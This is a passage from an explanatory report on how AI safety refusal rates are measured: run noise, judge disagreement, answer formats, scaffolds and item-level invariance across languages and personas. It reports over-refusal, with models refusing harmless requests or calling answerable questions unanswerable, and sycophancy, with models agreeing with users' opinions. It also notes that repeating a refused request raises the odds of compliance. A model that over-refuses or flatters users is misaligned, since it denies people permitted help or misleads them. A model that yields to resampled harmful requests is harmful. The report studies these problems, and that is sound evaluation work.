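| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

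The seed should have no effect at a temperature of zero, so the changes there must come from differences in the arithmetic or from the judge. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 came from the judge alone.

These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a request counts as changed if even one of its 20 runs gets a different label. If a model refuses a request 99 per cent of the time, there is still about an 18 per cent chance that at least one of 20 runs will get another answer. Many of the changes were also between refusal and partial compliance. Averaged over the four models, 24.9 per cent of requests received more than one of the three labels, but only 11.4 per cent received full compliance in some runs and not in others.

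Instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama, 89 per cent of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A test without copyright requests would probably have found much less variation between runs.

Larsen concludes that testing each request once is unreliable. For Llama, the label from a single run matched the most common label 98.7 per cent of the time at a temperature of zero and 90.3 per cent at 1.0. The errors matter to anyone who needs to know how the model handles a particular request, but they largely cancel out in an overall refusal rate. Llama's labels at a temperature of 1.0 imply that one run of all 876 requests would typically give a refusal rate within about one percentage point of the average over many runs.

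A high average refusal rate doesn't stop someone from repeating a request until the model complies. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that at higher temperatures, models were more likely to give at least one real answer in ten attempts to requests they had refused at a temperature of zero. If a model refuses a request 95 per cent of the time, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will comply at least once in ten independent attempts.

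### More runs or more conditions

Repeating a prompt reduces the noise in its measured refusal rate but doesn't show how the model would respond in other settings. Suppose a model always refuses to write the fake bank message in half of all settings and refuses 40 per cent of the time in the other half. Its average refusal rate is 70 per cent, and its rate in any one setting is 30 points above or below that. The variance between settings is therefore 0.3², or 0.09.

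The run noise, P(1 − P), is zero in the settings where the model always refuses and 0.24 in the others, which averages to 0.12. If a tester picks n(c) settings at random and does n(r) runs in each, the expected squared error in the measured refusal rate is

squared error = 0.09 / n(c) + 0.12 / [n(c) × n(r)]

The square root of this gives the typical error:

| Settings | Runs in each | Total answers | Typical error |
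|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 46 points |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 32 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 14 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 points |

Repeating runs in one setting never brings the error below 30 points. Ten answers from ten settings give a much better estimate than a hundred answers from one setting.

In Jordan's experiment, most of the variation in the technique's effect on compliance came from real differences between the 60 requests. Testing more requests would have made the estimates more precise, but running each one more than ten times would have added little.

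## How judges, answer formats and scaffolds change the score

A refusal rate depends on how it is measured as well as on the model. Replacing the judge, or the rule that turns answers into labels, can change the rate even when the model's answers stay the same. The required answer format, and any software between the question and the model, can change the answers themselves.

### Judges who read the same answers

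Messing kept the answers fixed and varied only the judging. Four models (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) each answered 36 prompts from AILuminate. Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Each judge used five wordings of the instructions at three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination, for a total of 50,760 judgements.

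Disagreement between the judges over particular answers made up 43.9 per cent of the variance in a single judgement (87 per cent on the log-odds scale). Most of the disagreement was over a few borderline cases.

The breakdown is very different for the average score over all the answers, which is what a benchmark publishes:

| Source | Share of variance in one judgement (%) | Share of variance in the average score (%) |
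|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree about a particular answer | 44 | 17 |
| Some judges are stricter than others in general | under 1 | 44 |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | about 1 | 12 |
| Some answers look less safe than others to all the judges | 18 | 21 |
| Chance and unexplained variation | 28 | under 1 |

Disagreement about one answer affects only that answer, so it tends to average out. The calculation divides its variance by 423, the number of answers times the number of judges, to find its effect on the average score. A judge's strictness affects every answer that judge scores, so the calculation divides the variance due to strictness only by three, the number of judges. If a tester uses only one judge, adding items therefore gives a more precise estimate of how that judge would score the model, but it doesn't reduce the error due to the judge's strictness.

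Messing also calculated a standard 95 per cent interval for each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature, using only the variation between answers. Only 80 per cent of these intervals contained the average over all the combinations.

The wording of the judge's instructions had little effect on single judgements. The interaction between wording and answer accounted for 4 per cent of the variance, and the other effects of wording for about 1 per cent at most. The users' requests and the models' answers stayed the same throughout, so this result doesn't show whether refusal depends on how a user phrases a request.

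Haiku is a smaller model than GPT-4o, which might explain why the judges disagreed. To check, Messing had nine judges label 24 of the items, in three groups of three. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 24 per cent of the variance among the original judges, 28 per cent among three open-weight models, and 61 per cent among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. So more capable judges don't necessarily agree more. But the shares are unstable, since the original judges' share was 44 per cent for all 141 answers and 24 per cent for this subset.

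Disagreement between judges can show where to look for errors. In a separate test of propaganda labelling, nine people and three judge models labelled 50 answers about state institutions. Messing divided the answers into thirds by how much the models' labels varied. The models matched the majority of the people every time in the most consistent third, but only 54.6 per cent of the time in the least consistent third. A tester with a limited budget for human labelling could spend it on answers on which the judges disagree. This wouldn't find mistakes that all the judges share, and averaging over more judges wouldn't remove them.

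### Similar rates from different labels

Two judges can report similar rates while disagreeing about many of the answers. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that can use tools such as search, two judge models had a kappa of only 0.52 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but the overall rates of harm they reported were within 8 percentage points of each other. GPT-4o, which the study used to label harmful answers, agreed with a human annotator on 86 per cent of its labels, with a kappa of 0.74.

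The paper attributes the disagreement between judges to noise near the threshold for harm. If so, the disagreement would matter little when ranking models scored by the same judge. But if a developer had promised to keep harmful answers below 5 per cent, a difference of up to 8 points between judges could decide whether the model passed.

A judge may also favour models from its own developer, which would be an interaction between model and judge. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the researchers had a Claude model relabel all 125 of GPT-4.1's answers to harmful requests.

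Tool use also affects the measured refusal rate. *Before Retrieval Begins* labels refusals only from written text, but its total includes responses to harmful requests in which the model runs a search and writes nothing. A model that tends to act before it writes will therefore have a lower refusal rate, and the rate alone can't show whether it would have declined after seeing the search results.

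A judge that works well on one kind of harm may not work well on another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares judges on six safety criteria and finds that their disagreement varies with both the criterion and the type of harm. Messing found that when a judge labelled the same answer repeatedly, the variance due to chance was about 33 times as large for answers about sex crimes as for those giving specialised advice.

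### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Many safety benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, although users normally get free-text answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compares the two formats using 220 questions, five models and 4,400 answers. Its October 2026 revision replaces the figures in earlier versions.

These are the percentages of safe or correct answers:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
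|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

For sycophancy and bias, a safe answer is one that doesn't give in to the user's opinion or to a stereotype. The open-ended format gave scores about 5 to 20 points higher on the three safety benchmarks. It gave lower scores on MMLU, perhaps because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing it.

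The format also affected which model scored higher. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1. On the open-ended versions, Opus scored 75.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0.

These gaps combine the effects of changing the answer format and changing the scoring method. A program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so some of the difference could come from a lenient judge. The MMLU result shows that the judge did not raise every score, but it had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on some and strict on others. Having the judge also score the multiple-choice answers would help separate the effect of format from that of scoring.

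Even errors in extracting the letter of a model's chosen option can change the score. Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one. Its accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7 to 93.0 per cent when the program took the last option mentioned as the answer. In another part of the project, a program read the "I" in phrases like "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. Correcting this reduced a 48-point gap between two pieces of agent software to 15 points.

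None of the benchmarks in the format comparison tests refusal. The closest evidence comes from the study of 15 identities by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, in which some models refused often when the prompt left the answer format open and almost never when it required a label. A strict answer format can apparently suppress refusal, at least in those models.

### Scaffolds that hide part of the question

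The main experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested the February 2026 versions of six models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. They answered 2,617 items from four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy questions and a test of refusal. The analysis covers 60,112 answers and leaves out Gemini's sycophancy results because they came from the wrong version of the model.

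Each model answered every item in four configurations. In the direct configuration, it received only the question. The ReAct scaffold let it reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call.

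The average rate of safe answers was 75.9 per cent in the direct configuration, 75.1 with ReAct and 75.0 with the critic. Map-reduce lowered it to 68.6 per cent, 7.3 points below the direct configuration.

Much of that fall seems to come from lost answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 reached the splitting step with their options, but only 8 of the 423 calls that answered the smaller questions included options. The model was in effect answering open-ended questions and then fitting the results to a multiple-choice test. The final call received the original question and its options, but it also had to combine the earlier answers.

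To test this explanation, the study gave the options back to every call, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. These are the percentages of safe answers:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 70.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 |
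| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Restoring the answer options recovered 91 per cent of the apparent loss of safety for Opus and none of it for Llama. The restored version also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery. Even so, in most of these models, much of the apparent loss came from questions that were missing their options. A company that used this scaffold would still get the worse answers, but more safety training might not fix them.

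The instructions inside a scaffold also affect the score. A follow-up experiment used three scaffolds with the same four calls but increasingly strict instructions to check for problems. Compared with answering directly, the strictest check for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ in all six models, by 2.3 points in Opus and 22.0 in Mistral. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, so the extra calls alone do not explain the drops.

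When the passage contained the answer, models under the strict check said that the question could not be answered 31.6 per cent of the time, up from 9.4 per cent. This is similar to over-refusal, since the models became more cautious when they should have answered. By contrast, the strictest check for misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA in all six models.

### The benchmark that tests refusal

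Only one of the four benchmarks concerns refusal. It combines 125 harmful requests and 375 harmless ones that look risky, drawn from two tests, XSTest and OR-Bench. The score is the percentage of requests that a model handles correctly. A model that never refused would score 75 per cent, slightly more than the six models' average of 74.5 per cent in the direct configuration.

Map-reduce raised this average by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2's refusal of harmless requests fell from 57.1 to 37.1 per cent, but Llama 4's refusal of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4 to 83.2 per cent. Because the benchmark has three harmless requests for every harmful one, a model that refused 10 points less often on both kinds would gain 5 points overall. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that map-reduce made models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Lost answer options can't explain the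 change, because these requests have no answer options.

The other scaffolds also had different effects here than on average. ReAct lowered the refusal score by about 5 points, compared with less than 1 point across all four benchmarks. The study predicted that the critic would increase over-refusal, but the rate rose only from 30.9 to 32.0 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The refusal benchmark needed a judge, because a program can't extract a refusal the way it extracts an answer letter. The main judge was Gemini 3 Flash, and Opus gave the same label in 94.7 per cent of the cases it checked, with a kappa of 0.86. In a smaller check that favoured longer answers, GPT-5.2's kappa with the study's labels was 0.49 for the refusal benchmark, compared with 0.78 to 0.95 for the other three.

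An earlier version of the paper had used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Its labels had a kappa of only 0.35 with Gemini's over 11,622 answers, partly because it could mistake an agent's long reasoning for partial compliance. The study compared five exploratory findings under both methods and concluded that the program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example:

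| Finding | Phrase-matching program | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |

Only the over-refusal finding was much the same under both scoring methods. The models' answers were the same each time, so the scoring error would have misled readers of the earlier version about the models.

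### Opposite effects in different models

Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score, which rose by 0.4 points, but it had large effects on two of the models. These are the percentages of answers that did not go along with the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
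| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Opus lost 16.8 points under map-reduce and Llama gained 18.8. The gap between them shrank from 38 points to about 2.

By the mean-square method, models account for about 73 per cent of the variance in this table, configurations for none, and noise and the interaction between model and configuration for the other 27 per cent. Noise could explain at most about a tenth of that 27 per cent. The G coefficient for one configuration is 0.73, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.32 to 0.96. Without the map-reduce column, G would be 0.97 and the interaction would be no larger than chance could produce, so a tester who had tried only the other three configurations would have concluded that scaffolds barely matter for sycophancy.

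Information about the user may help explain the difference between the models. The sycophancy questions include a description of the user, and when a model using map-reduce splits a question into smaller ones, it can repeat the user's politics, values or opinions or leave them out. Opus repeated them for 50.4 per cent of the items and Llama for 25.8 per cent. Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7 per cent of the time when it repeated these details and 46.0 per cent when it left them out. For Llama, the rates were 12.4 and 35.8 per cent.

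If this explanation is right, a scaffold can change the effect of a user's persona by controlling which calls include it. But the study did not control when the models repeated the details, and they may have done so mainly on questions where they would have agreed with the user anyway. An experiment to test the explanation would have to add or remove the details deliberately.

### Small shares of variance and large effects

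*Safety Under Scaffolding* also divides up the variance of all 60,112 answers, each scored 1 if safe and 0 if not:

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 1.5 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 |
| Model by scaffold | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 77.6 |

The benchmarks account for about 33 times as much variance as the scaffolds, mostly because they differ in difficulty and in what counts as safe. In the direct configuration, the average score was 33.8 per cent for sycophancy and 90.8 per cent for BBQ. Adding a very hard benchmark would increase the benchmarks' share without making the scaffolds any less important.

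The scaffolds' general effects accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the variance, but they typically moved the rate of safe answers by about 3 percentage points. About 74 per cent of all the answers were safe, so the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. Half a per cent of that is about 0.001, and its square root is about 0.03, or 3 points. The share is small because most of the total variance comes from differences between individual answers, and no scaffold effect could be that large.

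These general effects also leave out much of what scaffolds do. The largest range was for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, where the critic raised the score by 9.7 points and map-reduce lowered it by 37.8, a spread of 47.5 points. The fall under map-reduce divides roughly as follows:

| Part of the fall | Points | Where it appears in the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of map-reduce | −7.3 | Scaffold |
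| Extra effect on TruthfulQA | −12.0 | Scaffold by benchmark |
| Extra effect on DeepSeek | −7.8 | Model by scaffold |
| Extra effect on DeepSeek answering TruthfulQA | −10.7 | Three-way interaction |

Only the 7.3 points count towards the scaffolds' 0.5 per cent. The three-way interaction accounts for about 0.8 per cent of the total variance, which the study's table includes under everything else. The four parts add up to about 3.3 per cent, more than twice the share for general differences between models. That total corresponds to a typical shift of about 8 points for a particular model on a particular benchmark.

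The study's G coefficient measures how well an average over four benchmarks and four configurations would distinguish between models if a tester could have chosen other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate is 0.251 (95 per cent interval 0.000 to 0.879, from five models). It is low mainly because of the interaction between model and benchmark. For example, a model that resists bias well may still be sycophantic. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58.

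A low G for this average is therefore not evidence that refusal itself is unstable. To study refusal alone, one would treat the refusal benchmark as fixed and calculate how far the models' scores carry over between scaffolds. This is best done separately for harmful and harmless requests, since a scaffold that makes models less likely to refuse either kind can raise the combined score.

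## Testing whether a benchmark measures the same thing under every condition

MultiJail, a safety test in ten languages, includes a request about hot-wiring a car. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that one translation turned this into a request about warming a car. A model that refuses the English version and answers the translation has handled both correctly, but it would score as less safe in the second language.

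A G-study wouldn't reveal the problem, because it treats a refusal of an item as the same observation in every condition. The mistranslated item would add to the item-by-condition component, σ²(ic), but that component is a single total, so a tester couldn't tell from it which items had shifted or why. A shift that affected every item equally would instead add to the condition component, σ²(c), and look like a drop in the models' tendency to refuse. Before comparing refusal rates between personas or languages, a tester therefore has to check that the items still measure the same thing.

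A test has measurement invariance if models with the same underlying tendency to refuse have the same chance of each answer in every condition. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a formal version, from a 1993 paper by Meredith:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the level of the trait and g is the group. At any given trait level, the distribution of answers is the same in every group. In human testing, the groups are usually different people, such as speakers of two languages, whereas in a refusal test the groups are conditions and the same models are tested under each one.

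### Three levels of invariance

Psychologists test for invariance in steps. They usually start with a linear model, in which the score on an item is an intercept plus a loading multiplied by the level of the trait, plus noise. The intercept is the expected score when the trait is at zero, and the loading is how much the expected score rises with each unit of the trait.

| Level of invariance | What stays the same across conditions | What a tester can compare |
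|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go together as measures of one trait | Only the general structure of the test |
| Metric | Also the loading of each item | Gaps between models, and correlations with other measures |
| Scalar | Also the intercept of each item | Average levels in different conditions |

Models that refuse fraud requests may also tend to refuse weapons requests under a neutral system prompt. If the two tendencies are no longer correlated when the prompt tells the models to play a con artist, configural invariance fails, and a single refusal score no longer describes both. If they remain correlated but the fraud requests stop separating cautious models from permissive ones, metric invariance fails. A narrower gap between two models might then only mean that the test has become less sensitive. If only the intercepts change, scalar invariance fails, and the gaps between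 models remain comparable across prompts but the averages don't. The claim that a persona makes models less willing to refuse compares averages, so it requires scalar invariance.

Researchers disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the dispute in cross-cultural research, where some consider strict invariance too restrictive and others reply that conclusions are distorted without it. The human values index that the benchmark adapts lacks scalar invariance across countries. A practical compromise is to test items one at a time and set aside or correct those that shift between conditions.

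### How one item can shift

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it behaves differently in two conditions for models with the same underlying level. Because refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, testers usually look for DIF with a logistic model instead of a linear one. The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of refusal as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's general tendency to refuse. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a language model refuses the item half the time. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply the refusal rate rises with θ, much like a factor loading.

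For example, the request for a fake bank message might have a discrimination of 1.5, with a difficulty of 0 under a neutral system prompt and 0.8 under a persona prompt. A model at level 0.5 then has log odds of refusal of 1.5 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.75 under the neutral prompt, or a refusal rate of 68 per cent. Under the persona prompt, the log odds are 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.45, or a refusal rate of 39 per cent. The refusal rate falls by 29 percentage points although the model's level is the same.

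Discrimination can change too. If it fell from 1.5 to 0.5 while the difficulty stayed at 0, the same model's refusal rate would fall from 68 to 56 per cent. The rate for a model at level −0.5 would rise from 32 to 44 per cent. The gap between them would shrink from 36 points to 12, even though neither model's level had changed.

The bank's customers are in equal danger whether the persona has lowered the model's overall tendency to refuse or only changed how it responds to this item. But the distinction helps predict how the model will respond to other requests. If its overall tendency to refuse has fallen, it will probably refuse fewer harmful requests of other kinds too, whereas if only this item is affected, the problem may be confined to bank messages or to fraud.

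### Anchor items

The formula contains only the difference between θ and b. If the persona raised the difficulty of every item by 0.8, the answers would look exactly as if the items had stayed the same and every model's level had fallen by 0.8. Adding models or items wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

Testers get round this with anchor items, which they assume have the same difficulty in both conditions. They estimate each model's level under the persona from the anchors alone, and then check whether the other items fit that level. Suppose that the anchors also have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, so that the model refuses 68 per cent of them under the neutral prompt. Its 39 per cent refusal rate for the bank message under the persona could then mean any of the following:

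| Anchors refused under the persona | Estimated level of the model | Estimated difficulty of the bank message |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 57% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 39% | −0.3 | 0 |

These estimates are only as good as the anchors, which testers often choose from the same data by picking the items that seem to shift least. Zhang and colleagues tested their own version of this method on simulated data, where they knew which of 315 requests had shifted. The method had to pick 40 anchors. When half of the requests had shifted, some up and some down, only 4 per cent of the chosen anchors were bad. When all the shifts went in the same direction, the results were much worse:

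| Requests that had shifted | Bad anchors chosen by the method | Bad anchors chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 8% | 24% |
| 40% | 34% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |

Once half of the requests have shifted together, the method can misclassify them as the stable ones. This is likely with a persona that weakens refusal in general, because it would shift many harmful requests the same way. Testers who study personas may therefore need another way to choose anchors. For example, before anyone sees the results, they could ask experts which requests the persona gives no reason to treat differently. This could still fail if the persona affects every request.

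### Which traits refusal tests measure

Before looking for DIF, a tester needs to know how many traits the items measure. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 language models. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model one level per benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete results, to look for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could explain the correlations between those levels.

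One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance between models, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. The three factors were:

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests), with OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) |
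| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (harm that depends on context) |

Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer its harmless requests. Their scores on it correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with their scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging such benchmarks into one safety score cancels out part of what they measure.

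The evidence is stronger for two factors than for three. One standard criterion supported two when the researchers analysed individual items. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only benchmarks of the eight scored by matching text strings, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries, not necessarily validated traits.

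The study collected one response per item at temperature zero and didn't vary the persona. It therefore tests how refusal is structured across requests, but it can't show whether a persona would merge two of these factors or split one. The researchers also used their estimates to build short adaptive tests and to detect altered behaviour.

A single benchmark can also mix several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed HarmBench results for 81 language models from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. The benchmark contains direct harmful requests, requests placed in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. A statistical model with a separate trait for each kind of request predicted them better than the best single-trait model, with an average error (log loss) of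 0.258 against 0.322.

The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated strongly, at 0.79. Copyright correlated less strongly with them, at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions after they removed the copyright items, but by much less (0.278 against 0.293).

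Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that refusal in MultiJail mainly reflects one trait. Their largest factor was about seven times as strong as the next in MultiJail, but only 3.3 times as strong in a second benchmark, XSafety, barely above their cut-off of 3. The studies are compatible if models have one broad tendency to refuse and smaller tendencies that differ between kinds of request.

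Apparent DIF can also arise when an overall score combines several traits. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall levels on HarmBench. The two companies' models passed at different rates on 13 of the 398 items. When the researchers instead matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one item showed a difference. For example, if a company's models are unusually strict about copyright, matching by overall score could make many copyright items seem to have DIF. But the separate levels come from the same items, so matching on them could also hide real differences between the companies.

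The same study shows that DIF is different from a gap in average scores. Closed models passed 77.6 per cent of the items on average and open models 50.7 per cent, but no item showed DIF between the two groups. On each item, the open models did worse by about as much as their lower overall level predicted.

### Human questionnaires given to models

A psychological questionnaire designed for people can fail to measure the same traits in language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three language models a Big Five personality questionnaire. People's answers fall into five groups, one for each trait, but the models' answers did not, so the questionnaire failed even configural invariance. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Cronbach's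 alpha, a common reliability statistic, could still be high because it measures how consistent the answers are, not which trait they reflect.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found the same kind of problem in 56 models. Response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the question, accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models but only 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. *GYROval* cites correlations of +0.61 to +0.81 between models' scores on statements worded for a trait and their scores on statements worded against it. In people, these correlations are strongly negative, as they should be.

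In a refusal test, harmful and harmless requests play the role of a statement and its opposite, so what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness may be partly a response bias towards refusing. If a persona lowers this bias, the model will refuse fewer harmful requests even if it can still tell harmful from harmless.

### DIF between languages

Zhang and colleagues used DIF analysis to study refusal in ten languages. They sent MultiJail's 315 requests to 16 models from five companies, most of them at four temperature settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language. Their statistical model extends the two-parameter one:

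log odds of refusal = a × [(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]

The additional terms are the effect of the language on a particular model (δ), on all requests (γ) and on a particular request (τ). They correspond to the model-by-condition, condition and item-by-condition components of a generalizability study (G-study), but on the log-odds scale. τ is the differential item functioning (DIF). We can't separate γ from an equal change in δ for every model, because a language that makes every request harder to refuse produces the same answers as one that makes every model less inclined to refuse.

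In Javanese, 44 per cent of the non-anchor requests were harder for the models to refuse than in English, after allowing for the general effect of the language. The share was 34 per cent in Swahili and between 17 and 27 per cent in the other seven languages. Poor translation explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in these shifts in difficulty, although it produced some of the largest ones, including the request about warming a car. Native speakers examined 30 requests with large shifts and perfect translations, and judged that 12 involved a concept foreign to the culture or lost their threatening tone.

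The results for individual requests depend on the choice of reference language. When the researchers replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, two of these analyses typically shared only about 55 of their 100 largest shifts. The model rankings were more stable, with an average correlation of 0.88.

Shifts like these also occur outside safety tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about a hundred small models on translated maths and general-knowledge questions. On average, 48 per cent of the maths questions and 32 per cent of the knowledge questions showed DIF compared with English. Arithmetic means the same in every language, so DIF in a translated refusal test doesn't by itself show that a model's attitude to harm has changed.

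Discrimination was even less stable than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means the items have the same order in every language, the maths questions scored 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. This suggests that metric invariance also fails, although Dhar and colleagues couldn't test individual items for it because they had no anchors with stable discrimination. Model rankings were more stable. When the researchers used difficulty estimates from one language to select half the items, those items ranked new models in much the same order as the full test in another language, with typical correlations of 0.95 for maths and 0.88 for knowledge. A test can therefore contain many shifted items and still rank models well.

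No one appears to have published a DIF analysis of refusal across personas, whether given to the model or attributed to the user. The persona studies described earlier can't replace one, because Li and colleagues used harmful requests but tested only four models, while Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 16 models but only on harmless tasks. We therefore don't know whether a persona that reduces refusals lowers models' general tendency to refuse or mainly affects certain requests.

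### How many models a DIF test needs

None of these studies gives a validated minimum number of models. Stewart and colleagues included only companies with at least eight models, but call this a pragmatic rule. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that estimates from far fewer can be unreliable. They randomly split their models into two halves of fewer than a hundred each and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items had on average only 28 per cent of that discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised the figure to 68 per cent.

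By a rough calculation for the bank message, a tester needs about 43 models at that level, each answering once in each condition, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in refusal from 68 to 39 per cent. A tester who checks 400 items and corrects for the number of comparisons needs about 119. Both figures assume that the anchors are sound, the tester knows each model's level exactly and the models are independent.

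Models are rarely independent of each other, because those from the same company share training data and methods. Different settings of the same model are even less independent. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two configurations of the same model differed in level by 0.04 on average, while configurations of different models with similar overall failure rates differed by 0.47. The 61 configurations therefore provide little more information about differences between models than the 16 models alone.

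### Testing whether two scores are equivalent

A developer with only a few models can use an equivalence test to check whether the models' scores stay the same across conditions. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because a small study will often find no significant difference even when there is a large one. For an equivalence test, the developer first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a fall larger than the margin, and another does the same for a rise. In practice, the scores pass if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

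*Safety Under Scaffolding* set a margin of 2 percentage points before collecting its data. Adding a critic lowered the average rate of safe answers by 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.4 to −0.3. The whole interval was within the margin, so the critic passed. The fall was also statistically significant, but a difference can be real and still be too small to matter.

The average hides much larger changes on single benchmarks. The table shows each scaffold's effect in percentage points, using only the items that a model answered both with and without the scaffold:

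| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 (passes) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (passes) | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (passes) | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Refusal | −5.2 | −0.5 (passes) | +6.7 |

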